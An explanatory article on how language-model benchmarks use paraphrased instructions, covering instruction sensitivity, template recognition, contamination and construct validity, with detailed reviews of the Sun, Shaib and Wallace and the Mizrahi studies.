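# Paraphrased instructions in language-model benchmarks: how they are built and what they show

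## Why benchmarks word the same task in several ways

A benchmark for language models is a set of test tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers run several models on it and compare their scores. A model receives each task as a written instruction, which the benchmark's designers could have worded differently. Most benchmarks use one wording per task. Some use several, and their designers compare or average the scores across the wordings.

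Benchmarks word the same task in several ways mainly out of concern that a model may answer well because its training data included the instruction's wording. A simpler reason is that people phrase requests in many ways, and a score on one phrasing covers only one of them.

### The parts of a prompt

LMentry, a 2023 benchmark of simple language tasks, includes the task of writing a word that does not contain a given letter. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) collected many ways of asking for this in *State of What Art?*. The text that goes to the model is the prompt. Its fixed part, the instruction template, states the task and leaves a gap for the item, as in "Write a word that excludes the letter" followed by a placeholder. In this task, an item is a single letter plus the condition that a correct answer must meet, so there are only twenty-six items in English. In a benchmark of school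 mathematics, an item is a whole word problem with its numerical answer.

A prompt may also fix the form of the answer. One template in the collection ends with "Output word:", presumably to get a bare word instead of a sentence. The form matters because of the scoring rule, which the model is not shown. Suppose a crude program searches the whole reply for the forbidden letter. If that letter is "e", the reply "cat" gets full credit, but "Here is one: cat" gets none because "Here" and "one" contain an "e". An instruction that happens to draw chatty replies would then lower the score of a model that can avoid letters.

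Most benchmarks use rule-based scoring. A program looks for an exact match, extracts a pattern from the reply, or compares the probabilities that the model gives to each option. The alternative is a model judge, a second language model that decides whether the answer is correct. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, pointed out a problem with comparing probabilities. The probability of a "yes" is divided among the many ways of saying yes, so they listed the permitted answers at the end of the prompt.

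A benchmark's published wording is the instruction template it was released with. A paraphrase is a different wording meant to ask for exactly the same task and the same form of answer. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the letter task, for example, makes a small paraphrase. In tests by Mizrahi and colleagues, that change raised the score of Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, from 0.19 to 0.81. It lowered the score of the smaller Flan-T5-Large from 0.54 to 0.12, so it is hard to argue that "lacks" is simply the clearer word. Both models are tiny and old by the standards of 2026. This variation in a model's score across paraphrases is called instruction sensitivity, and researchers usually report it as a standard deviation.

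### Familiar wordings and memorised items

Models like these learned to follow instructions through instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks stated as instructions with example answers. Wei and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates by hand for each. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a dataset for judging whether a film review is favourable also produced requests to write a film review. They picked one of the templates at random for each training example. Each dataset was capped at 30,000 examples, so a single wording could appear with about 3,000 different examples. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes a similar public collection, for which volunteers from the research community answered an open call and contributed 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, an average of 11.7 per dataset.

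Training on ten or twelve wordings of a task covers only a few of the ways a person might ask for it. Some of what the model learns will be general, but some may be an association between a particular wording and the kind of answer that usually follows it. That association helps when a benchmark uses the same or similar wording. Answering well because the wording of an instruction is familiar from training is called template recognition. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) showed that it happens in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, which found that instructions from the training set earned higher scores than new ones with the same meaning. For most recent models, outsiders cannot look up whether a benchmark's wording was in the training text, because the developers do not publish that text.

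Item memorisation occurs when the test item, or a near copy, was in the training data and the model recalls the answer. It helps with only that item, but under almost any instruction, whereas template recognition helps with every item put into the familiar template, including new ones.

Rewording the instruction can reveal only whether a model recognises the template. If only the instruction changes, a model that relies on the template loses points, but a model that has memorised the items does not. To detect memorised items, a tester has to change the question itself, as Cohen Inger, Elisha and colleagues do in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* by rephrasing the benchmark's inputs.

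Paraphrasing a question may not remove the advantage a model gains from having seen its answer. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four candidate values. The correct value was recorded in a private registry, so a model could not work it out by reasoning. Singh then trained two versions of each model for each programming language and gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore had one score from a version that had seen its answer and one from a version that had not. The versions without the answer scored about 25 per cent, which is chance. Seeing the answer raised scores by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, 6.3 on average. When Singh paraphrased the task text, the average gain was still 6.3 points. Renaming the tables and data fields reduced it to about 4.

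The paraphrase result is less general than it looks, because each task carried an opaque key, a code unique to that task, which stayed the same in every version of the text. The models had learned which value went with which key, so paraphrasing the rest of the text did not remove the cue. Ordinary exam questions have no such code, but a light paraphrase usually keeps their names and figures, which could serve as similar cues.

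A model can also be familiar with the form of a task rather than with a particular wording or item. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared models from before and after November 2023 on two benchmarks, ARC (school-level questions) and HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning). The usual scoring method takes the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability. Under this method, newer models did no better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with all four options shown, the newer models did much better than the older ones. Memorised items are an unlikely explanation, because the questions had not changed. The newer models had probably had more practice at multiple choice. Paraphrases will not reveal this advantage,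 because a paraphrase by definition keeps the form of the answer, so the practice helps equally with every version.

### One wording, a few, or a large pool

The most common design uses only the published wording. Mizrahi and colleagues place MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM, three of the best-known benchmarks of the time, in this group. The design takes few resources, and everyone's scores refer to the same text. That text is also public, whereas the same researchers complain that the developers of LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose the templates behind their reported scores.

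Other designers fix a few wordings and average over them. LMentry has three per task. *TREAT* (2025), a test framework for models that write and check program code, also averages over several prompts, and its results suggest why. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked ten places lower at detecting security flaws under one prompt than under another, though the choice of prompt made little difference on other tasks. Wei and colleagues averaged over up to ten templates to estimate the score that a typical instruction would get. They also reported the score of the template that did best on a separate set of development examples, and their headline result, that their model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, uses that more flattering figure.

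The remaining design samples wordings from a large pool. Mizrahi and colleagues had roughly 175 or more paraphrases per task, too many to run in full on OpenAI's paid models, so they drew one paraphrase at random for each item and repeated this twenty times. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) uses a similar design with fewer runs, spreading ten wordings evenly across each dataset and reading the score as an average over wordings. On 12 of its 16 datasets, at least one wording gave a significantly different result from the baseline wording, and no wording was best on every dataset. Testing a hundred items under ten wordings takes a thousand runs per model, while giving each item one wording takes a hundred. However, hard items then become difficult to distinguish from awkward wordings, since no item appears under two wordings.

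To see how much the design can matter, suppose two models take the same test under ten wordings, the published one and nine paraphrases.

| | Published wording | Each of the nine paraphrases | Mean of ten | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

A's mean is (0.90 + 9 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.63, so B leads by 0.12 on the mean, although A leads by 0.15 on the published wording. Averaging over three wordings, including the published one, would give A (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.70, which puts B ahead but still overstates A's ten-wording mean by 0.07. A tester who drew one of the ten wordings at random would have a one in ten chance of ranking A first.

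Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the summary score should depend on the use, so the mean is not always the right one. For example, a firm that will only ever send the published wording should buy model A. Model A may have recognised the template, but the pattern in the table would also appear if the scoring program happened to suit the replies that the published wording draws, or if a batch of the paraphrases were bad.

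Such reversals also happen with real models. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tests six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for purposes such as search, with about forty prompts per task. By choosing prompts that suited a particular model, the researchers could move any of the six to first place, including models that came last under the default prompts. The models were small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately chose prompts to distort the ranking. But a developer who tunes the prompt for their own model and leaves competitors on the default is doing a mild version of the same thing, and the researchers found that this alone could move a model by several places.

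### What the score is supposed to measure

Whether 0.90 or 0.63 better describes model A depends on what the test is for. The 0.90 is correct as a measure of how well A does the task when asked in these exact words, but people who read benchmark tables generally want to know whether it can also do the task when asked in other words.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Psychologists needed the idea because they cannot observe a personality trait directly, only answers to a questionnaire. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, takes it from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and applies it to language models, because users care about a mathematics benchmark only as a measure of whether the system can do mathematics.

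The field has not met this standard especially well. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, selected from some 46,000 papers at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts assessed them with a common questionnaire. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Exact matching was part of the scoring in 81.3 per cent. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, such as the data notation JSON, which a model can get wrong even when its answer is right. On a sample of 46 papers that two people read, agreement between readers was only moderate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies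 release without a conference paper.

Three of the review's eight recommendations concern wording. Bean and colleagues ask designers to include variations of the input, since models are known to react to small changes in a prompt. They note that asking the same question in several phrasings, which would be unusual in a human exam, could make a language model's results more robust. They place this advice under representative sampling, which fits the idea that any one wording is a sample from many possible ones. They also ask designers to measure how much the required answer format affects the score, and to check that the program used to read the answers is accurate.

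Their remaining advice concerns contamination, the presence of test material in training data. They recommend that designers test for it, keep some items unpublished, and check whether the source material is already in common training collections. Their example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They would have liked it to include reworded questions for robustness and, as a separate measure, held-back items and a canary string, a unique marker that makes the dataset easy to find in training text. They interpret models' markedly lower scores on new problems of the same kind as a likely sign of contamination.

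None of this is settled practice yet. NIST, the American standards agency, released draft guidance on benchmark evaluations for comment in early 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

Rewording a benchmark's instructions raises the questions of whether a model's score stays the same and, if it does, whether that shows the model understood the task. Newer models seem to be less affected by rewording. Flan-T5-XL failed on "excludes" and "lacks", whereas *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), whose latest tests cover models of 2026, reworded engineering problems and found no significant change in any of eleven models' scores.

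The second question is harder, and good results on the first make it more pressing. Model B would be expected to score a flat 0.75 if it understood the instruction in all ten versions, but also if it mostly ignored the instruction and guessed the task from the item. Guessing is not difficult when the item is a film review followed by the options "positive" and "negative". Testing a model on ten wordings of the same task cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

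## Instructions seen in training against new ones: the experiment of Sun, Shaib and Wallace

In 2023, Sun and colleagues measured how much language models gain from familiar wording in instructions. They used models whose training instructions are public, so they could test each one on the same items with instructions from its training set and with new ones, then compare the scores.

### How the researchers gathered the instructions

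Thirty-six graduate students in natural language processing wrote the new instructions. They were unpaid volunteers with some experience of instruction-tuned models. About a dozen students worked on each task. Each saw a description of the task, a sample item and an example instruction, then wrote the one instruction they expected to work best. The researchers asked for no more than half an hour of each student's time.

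This produced 319 instructions. The main comparison uses 160 of them, with 20 for MMLU and 10 for each of 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a selection of 24 BIG-bench tasks. MMLU consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and the students wrote general multiple-choice instructions that apply to all of them.

To collect the seen instructions, the researchers searched by hand through the training collections of the Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0++ model families. Alpaca is a version of Meta's LLaMA trained on about 52,000 instruction tasks, and T0++ was trained on the public collection that research volunteers wrote. The researchers kept only templates general enough to fit any task of a given type, such as "Pick one category for the following text", followed by the options and the text. Flan-T5's collection had 50 such templates for question answering, 18 for two-way classification and 35 for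 classification into several categories, while T0++'s had only 13, 7 and 8.

For scoring, the researchers took whichever permitted answer the model rated most probable, so a chatty reply cost nothing.

The seen and new instructions differ in more than familiarity. The seen ones are generic, while most of the new ones describe a particular task, some of them carelessly. One student wrote "You are a master at solving logic grid puzzles" and left out the answer options. Another asked for an explanation as well as an answer. So not all of the students' instructions are strict paraphrases.

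### Results by model and type of task

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when new instructions replaced seen ones.

| Model | MMLU | Question answering | Two-way classification | Multi-class classification | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
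| Alpaca 13B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |
| T0++ 11B | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |

Every model did worse overall with new instructions, by 3.8 points on average. The paper reports a drop of more than five points in its text and 6.9 for Flan-T5 11B in its introduction, but its results table supports neither figure. Sun and colleagues added significance tests across datasets in a later version, submitted to the ICLR 2024 conference, and found the drop significant for every model except T0++.

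Scores also varied more under the new instructions. For Flan-T5 11B, the standard deviation across wordings rose from 2.1 points to 5.2. The increase was largest on a task in which the model picks the right description of a piece of code. Seen instructions averaged 83.6 on this task with a standard deviation of 1.7, and new ones averaged 72.9 with a standard deviation of 22.2. Presumably several of the students' wordings worked about as well as the seen ones and a few failed badly.

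The largest drops in the table come from single datasets. The multi-class column covers only two datasets. On one, where the task is to name the language of a sentence, both Alpaca models did slightly better with new instructions. The whole loss comes from the other, VitaminC, where the model has to decide whether a quotation from Wikipedia supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Alpaca 7B fell from 51.4 to 18.1 there, and Alpaca 13B from 54.9 to 23.6. Random guessing among three answers would score about 33, so the models were probably favouring one answer that was usually wrong. Without the multi-class column, each Alpaca model would have lost 2.3 points on average, about the same as Flan-T5.

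T0++'s drop on two-way classification comes mostly from WinoWhy, in which the model judges whether an explanation of what a pronoun refers to is correct. T0++ scored 99.6 with seen instructions and 60.9 with new ones, and both Flan-T5 models lost about 16 points. The seen templates in this category are for yes-or-no tasks, but eight of the ten student instructions for WinoWhy ask for "correct" or "incorrect". Because the answer words changed along with the wording of the task, these drops cannot be attributed to wording alone. On the other three two-way datasets, Flan-T5 11B scored 2.6 points higher with the new instructions.

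Performance on MMLU hardly dropped, except for Alpaca 7B. The researchers attribute this to the single familiar form of all MMLU questions, which made the students' general instructions similar to those in the training sets.

The researchers tested Flan-T5 models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters, plus a related model with 20 billion, and found no significant relation between model size and the gap in performance between seen and new instructions. When they gave Llama 2 the same Alpaca training as the original LLaMA, it scored higher on every type of task, but the gap narrowed on some types and widened on others.

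### A wrong instruction from the training set

A drop alone is fairly weak evidence of template recognition, because the students may have written worse instructions, and in some cases they did. A further experiment avoids this objection by using instructions that are familiar but wrong.

Sun and colleagues ran Flan-T5 11B on seven BIG-bench datasets with six kinds of instruction. Some of the instructions were misleading, meaning that they asked for a different task from the one the items are scored on. To make these, the researchers searched the training set for a task of the same general type, such as classification, but with a quite different subject, and put the new items into its template. For instance, when the item was to name the language of a sentence, the model might be told to name the category that four words belong to, with the languages listed as the possible categories.

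| Instruction | In the training set? | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the most similar training task | Yes | 60.5 |
| From a different, unsuitable training task | Yes | 57.4 |
| Written by the students | No | 56.8 |
| Written by the task's author in BIG-bench | No | 56.4 |
| Nonsense | No | 39.3 |
| From the most similar task, but negated | Altered | 30.0 |

The model did better with the wrong instruction than with either kind of correct one. The wrong instruction describes a different task, so a clearer task description can't explain the result. The obvious explanation is that the text was familiar. This result therefore points to template recognition more directly than the drops in the main comparison do.

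The wrong instructions led the students' by only 0.6 points, however, with standard deviations of about 2. They scored higher on four of the seven datasets and lower on three. On Flan-T5 3B, the students' instructions scored higher, at 55.3 against 52.2, according to an appendix to the conference version. A safer conclusion is that a wrong but familiar instruction did about as well as a correct new one. That is still hard to explain if the model works out what to do from the meaning of the instruction.

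The familiar answer format could also explain the result, not just the familiar wording, because the wrong instructions still told the model, in effect, to choose one of the listed options. A model given a sentence and a list of languages can guess the task, even if the instruction is about four words and their category. The researchers lean towards this explanation, concluding that the model responds to the general kind of task, such as classification, and much less to the details.

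The nonsense instructions might have settled the matter, but they do not. One reads "The council of street raccoons demands you respond to their inquisition". As printed, most of them have a gap for the text and none for the answer options, so they remove the answer format along with the meaning. Their low average could be due to either. (On one dataset, about the meanings of combined concepts, nonsense scored 63.7 and the task author's own instruction 58.3.)

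Showing Alpaca 7B a worked example reduced its drop on MMLU from 2.2 points to 1.1. This fits the answer-format explanation, since an example makes the format clear. But an example also makes the task clear, and the benefit varied with the choice of example.

The instructions had some effect on the model's answers. The negated instructions asked for a wrong answer, so a low score shows that the model responded to the negation. Accuracy fell steeply on five datasets. It hardly fell on a sixth, and it rose slightly, from 62.8 to 65.5, on a test of reasoning about what people know and believe, where the instruction was to give the opposite of the correct answer.

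Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, compared a familiar kind of task with an unfamiliar one on the same items. Each item was a sentence that mentions two entities, such as a person and an institution. In the unfamiliar task, which was outside the model's training, the instructions asked it to classify the relation between the entities. In the familiar task, they presented the same problem as multiple choice, with each possible relation written out as a statement. Flan-T5 11B scored lower on the unfamiliar task in all four datasets, by 0.2 to 18.9 points, but Flan-T5 3B scored higher on it in two. The design also cannot isolate the effect of familiarity, because a written-out statement is easier to interpret than a label like "per:employee_of".

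### Distances inside the model

If familiar wording helps, a new instruction should reduce performance less the more similarly the model processes it to a familiar one. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can treat hidden states as points in space and measure the distance between two prompts.

Sun and colleagues took the hidden state in the second-to-last layer as the model produced the first token of its answer, and measured the distance from each new instruction to the nearest seen one. In Flan-T5 11B the average distance was 19.8 on MMLU, where new instructions lowered scores by 0.5 points, and 37.9 on question answering from BIG-bench Lite, where they lowered scores by 3.4. The two kinds of classification fell in between on both measures. This fits the explanation for MMLU, but the relation across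 individual results was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The hidden state is measured near the end of the model's processing, when it largely reflects the word the model is about to produce. An instruction that leads to "correct" instead of "yes" would probably lie far from the seen ones for that reason alone. A large distance could therefore come from an unfamiliar answer format as easily as from unfamiliar wording.

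Changing the distance gives somewhat better evidence than measuring it. The researchers trained a short string of artificial tokens, placed before the prompt, to make the model respond similarly to an instruction and to GPT-4's paraphrases of it. On BIG-bench Lite, this raised accuracy with new instructions by 1.8 points for Flan-T5 3B and 3.7 for Alpaca 7B, while accuracy with seen instructions barely changed. For Flan-T5 3B, the average distance shrank in three of the four groups of tasks. Most later remedies involve training on more varied instructions.

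Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put the link between distance and output into a formula. Suppose two prompts with the same meaning give the hidden states h₀ and h₁ at some layer, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The gradient g records how strongly log p responds to small movements of the hidden state away from h₀. For a small movement, the change in log p is roughly the gradient multiplied by the movement, direction by direction, and added up. By a standard inequality, that sum cannot exceed the product of the two lengths:

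|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

So a rewording can change the answer a great deal only if it moves the hidden state far or the output is very sensitive to that movement. In an invented example, a distance of 70 and a gradient of length 0.01 give a limit of 0.7, enough for the probability of the correct answer to double or halve.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which moves pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models scatter equivalent prompts when they should group them. The comparison is not quite fair, because they rescaled the image model's states to equal length but apparently not the language model's. Hidden states tend to get longer in later layers, so some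 of the growth may be unrelated to meaning.

The formula is also an approximation that holds for small movements, and a movement of 70 may not be small. Even where the formula holds, a high limit allows a large change but does not cause one. To test for a cause, Liu and Chu set the difference between the two hidden states to zero at a chosen layer, and the model's sensitivity to the prompt fell consistently. This is not very surprising, because removing the difference takes away much of what the later layers could respond to.

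Their other main finding is that the template accounted for more of the variation in the correct answer's raw score than the question did, in all but the two smallest GPT-2 models. They tested this by combining 12 templates with 500 questions from each dataset. However, a template could raise or lower the raw scores of all the options together, which would leave the chosen answer unchanged.

The models in this study have at most 4 billion parameters, and the GPT-2 and Pythia models were never instruction-tuned. Prompts with the same meaning therefore produce different hidden states even in models that have no instruction templates from training. The distance between hidden states may explain how a change of wording affects the answer, but it does not show that the model is responding to a template familiar from training.

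### Single words from the training templates

A model might also react to words that its training templates used for particular tasks. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, tested this on three models trained on Google's FLAN templates. They kept the original instruction and added a phrase that should make no difference, as in "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text". They replaced "text" with nouns typical of the templates for certain tasks, such as "summaries", "hypotheses" or "questions". Combining eight nouns with ten synonyms for "unrelated" gave 80 versions.

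The largest model, Flan-UL2 with 20 billion parameters, scored 53.1 per cent on MMLU without the phrase. With the phrase, it averaged 48.8 when only the synonym for "unrelated" varied and 37.1 when the noun "text" varied too. Flan-T5 3B fell only from 47.1 to 46.3 on MMLU with the full set of phrases. Both models lost more on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks with more varied answer formats.

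Suzuki and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the templates, and the difference between "text" and the task nouns supports that interpretation. But the results for individual words fit it only partly. For Flan-UL2 on MMLU, "questions" lowered the score by 35.1 points and "answers" by only 1.2, although both are typical template words.

The scoring probably also exaggerates the effect. The researchers counted a reply as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly. A loss of 35.1 points leaves Flan-UL2 at 18 per cent, while choosing at random among four options would score about 25 per cent. Many of its replies were therefore probably not valid options, and these counted as wrong regardless of the model's ability to answer the question.

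In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng tested more directly how much of an instruction's content matters in training. They trained models on task definitions from which they had removed all meaning except the range of possible outputs, and compared them with models trained on the original instructions. Suzuki and colleagues cite that work for the concern that models may learn only surface patterns from templates.

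### Small models with public training data

All the models that Sun and colleagues tested have 20 billion parameters or fewer, which was modest even in 2023, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Later research still links fragility to instruction tuning. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that blocking tokens that a model's usual answers depend on lowered output scores by 17 to 48 per cent in instruction-tuned models, but had only small and inconsistent effects in their untuned counterparts. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that the scores of instruction-tuned models fell sharply on altered versions of mathematics benchmarks.

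The experiment is also hard to repeat, because it requires the list of instructions the model was tuned on. Sun and colleagues had to leave out Llama 2-Chat, an openly downloadable model, because Meta had not released its instruction-tuning data. Even for Flan-T5, "new" means only that an instruction was missing from the instruction-tuning set. Phrases like "The following is a multiple-choice question" must be common in the general web text that models are trained on before that stage.

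## Five thousand paraphrased instructions: the study by Mizrahi and colleagues

In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues collected many paraphrases of the instructions for each task, ran models on all of them and measured how much the scores varied. They did not compare seen wordings with new ones, so they did not need a model's training instructions. Their design shows how much a published score or ranking depends on the wording, whatever the reason, but it cannot show whether a model had met a wording in training.

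Of the 39 tasks, 10 come from LMentry, 15 from BIG-bench Hard and 14 from BIG-bench Lite. For BIG-bench Lite, the researchers reused the instructions that Sun and colleagues' graduate students had written, 7 to 12 per task. They produced their own for the other 25 tasks. They chose the ten LMentry tasks on which earlier models had done worst because they expected hard tasks to bring out the differences between models. The results may therefore overstate how sensitive models are on LMentry as a whole.

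### Generating and filtering the paraphrases

The researchers started from published wordings of the tasks and had GPT-3.5-Turbo write new instruction templates by three methods.

The simplest method was to ask the model to rephrase the seed. In the chain-of-thought method, named after the technique of having a model work through steps before it answers, the model first described the task and then wrote various templates. For the letter task, the description might be "given a letter, reply with a word in which it does not occur" (an invented example), and a template written from that description can differ more from the seed than a rephrasing would. The gradual method used three separate requests. The model described the task from the seed, then wrote an instruction from examples of inputs and correct outputs, and finally turned the instruction and the examples into a template.

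A member of the research group read all the results and rejected those that were incoherent or did not fit the task.

| Method | LMentry: written | LMentry: valid | BIG-bench Hard: written | BIG-bench Hard: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 461 | 88.5% | 734 | 85.4% |
| Chain of thought | 1,286 | 96.0% | 775 | 81.3% |
| Gradual | 652 | 78.8% | 1,091 | 85.9% |
| All | 2,429 | 90.0% | 2,615 | 84.5% |

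The totals are slightly larger than the sums for the three methods, apparently because they also include the published wordings. Chain of thought was the most reliable method on LMentry and the least reliable on BIG-bench Hard.

The often-quoted figure of 5,000 paraphrases is the number before filtering, which about 4,400 passed. The paper also reports averages of 240 and 175 validated paraphrases per task for the two benchmarks, but these match the unfiltered counts. The filtered counts give averages of about 219 and 147.

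A second annotator checked 375 of the templates, 15 from each task. The two annotators gave the same verdict on 95.3 per cent of the LMentry templates and 91.6 per cent of those for BIG-bench Hard. Such high agreement is easy to reach when most templates are valid, because two people who approved nearly everything at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

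Kappa was 0.77 for LMentry and 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard. Chance agreement on BIG-bench Hard works out at about 83 per cent, and the annotators' actual agreement was only about halfway between that and full agreement. Mizrahi and colleagues call the agreement reliable, which seems fair for LMentry and a little generous for BIG-bench Hard. The annotators judged only whether a template was coherent and relevant. That is a looser standard than requiring exactly the same task and form of answer, and later researchers have built stricter checks.

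The researchers ran 16 openly available instruction-tuned models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, and tested four OpenAI models on a smaller scale. They tested each wording on 100 randomly chosen items. The models did so badly on BIG-bench Hard that the researchers kept only the 11 largest and added an example of the expected answer format to every wording. They report about 6.5 million instances, each one model's answer to one item under one wording. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

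### Pairs that differ by a word or a punctuation mark

Some of the paraphrases happened to be almost identical, so the researchers could measure the effect of a single small edit, such as changing "excludes" to "lacks". The scores are consistent with a test of all 26 letters, on which Flan-T5-XL went from 5 correct answers to 21 and Flan-T5-Large went from 14 to 3. Averaged over all the template pairs that differ only in this word, the edit raised Flan-T5-XL's score by 46 points and lowered Flan-T5-Large's by 28. None of the other 14 models' scores changed by more than 15 points.

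These are some of the other pairs that the researchers picked out:

| Edit | Task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "contain" to "have" | Word without a letter | Falcon 7B | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| "contain" to "have" | Word without a letter | Flan-T5-XXL | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Full stop to colon | Word without a letter | Nous-Hermes 13B | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| "word" to "term" | Word without a letter | text-davinci-003 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
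| Comma to colon | Which of two words rhymes | text-davinci-002 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

A few of these are open to objection. A "term" can consist of several words, so a model that replies with a longer phrase has followed the instruction and is more likely to use the forbidden letter. In the rhyming task, guessing between the two words would score about 0.5, so text-davinci-002, which scored 0.08, probably replied mostly with something other than a plain choice. Strict scoring may have inflated differences of this kind, a possibility that later researchers tested.

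The table also shows extreme cases. The researchers charted the average effect of 22 common edits on each of the 16 open models, and about four fifths of those 352 averages are below 10 points, though some are no doubt small only because the model failed under both wordings. The most damaging edit was putting "Q:" in front of the instruction. It lowered the scores of six models by 20 points or more, including 61 for Minotaur 15B, and made almost no difference to most of the rest. A designer could not have avoided such drops by following a simple rule about clear wording, because the same edit could help one model and harm another.

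### Whether different wordings rank the models in the same order

If a change of wording raised or lowered all the models' scores together, a benchmark with one wording could still rank them correctly. Mizrahi and colleagues checked this with Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings of the same things agree. Each wording gives one ranking of the models by score. W is 1 when all the wordings give the same ranking, and close to 0 when the rankings do not agree.

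To calculate it, add up each model's ranks over all the wordings. When the wordings agree, these totals are far apart, because the best model collects only first places and the worst only last places. When the wordings disagree, every model collects a mixture and the totals are close together. W compares the actual spread of the totals with the largest possible one:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of wordings, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. With three wordings and three models, if all three wordings give the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, S is 18 and W is 1. If one wording swaps the top two models, the totals are 4, 5 and 9, and W falls to 0.78. If that wording reverses the whole order instead, the totals are 5, 6 and 7, and W falls to 0.11.

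With a hundred wordings or more, W is practically the same as the average rank correlation between two wordings picked at random.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Lowest W | Median W | Highest W | Tasks with a significant wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMentry | 10 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 10 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 11 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 7 |

The task of writing a word without a given letter has the lowest value in the table, so the "excludes" and "lacks" example comes from the task where the rankings agreed least across wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues treat values below 0.85 as weak or moderate agreement. This is a strict standard, and a reader could reasonably consider the BIG-bench Hard rankings fairly stable, but the LMentry rankings are unstable even by a looser standard.

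Several differences between the benchmarks could explain the gap. The wordings for BIG-bench Hard included an example of the answer format, its tasks require choosing among options or categories, and the smallest models were not tested on it. If the format example explains the gap, much of the instability on LMentry came from models failing to present answers in the expected format.

The last column of the table gives the results of the Friedman test, which checks whether some wordings consistently earn higher scores than others across the models. They did on 21 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases. This finding is separate from the low values of W, because a wording can be harder for every model without changing their order. On BIG-bench Hard's sports questions, the wording effect was very strong, yet W was 0.87, the highest on that benchmark. On its film recommendation task,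 W was the lowest, at 0.63, and the test found no significant wording effect. There the models changed places without any wording being generally better, and only such changes in order make a ranking based on one wording unfair to particular models.

The researchers also looked for the two wordings of each task that disagreed most, as measured by Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs that two wordings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, with a small correction for ties. In 15 of the 25 tasks, the most divergent wordings had a negative tau, so they disagreed on the order of most pairs of models. On one BIG-bench Hard task, T0++ came first under one wording and ninth under another. But 200 wordings make 19,900 pairs, and the worst of so many would look bad even if wordings usually agreed. W is better evidence because it takes all the wordings into account.

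Mizrahi and colleagues considered whether some of the paraphrases could have been in the models' training data. To address this, they turned to the students' instructions for BIG-bench Lite, which were written after the models were trained. Rankings varied there too, although wording had a significant effect on only 7 of the 14 tasks. With about ten wordings per task instead of a couple of hundred, the test had much less chance of detecting an effect. The remaining variation suggests that models can be sensitive to wording even when all the wordings are new to them.

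The published wordings often gave unrepresentative scores. With them, Alpaca 13B scored more than one standard deviation above its average on seven of the ten LMentry tasks, while Flan-T5-XXL scored 3.8 standard deviations below its average on one. The OpenAI models scored higher with the published wording than their estimated average over the paraphrases in 72.5 per cent of cases.

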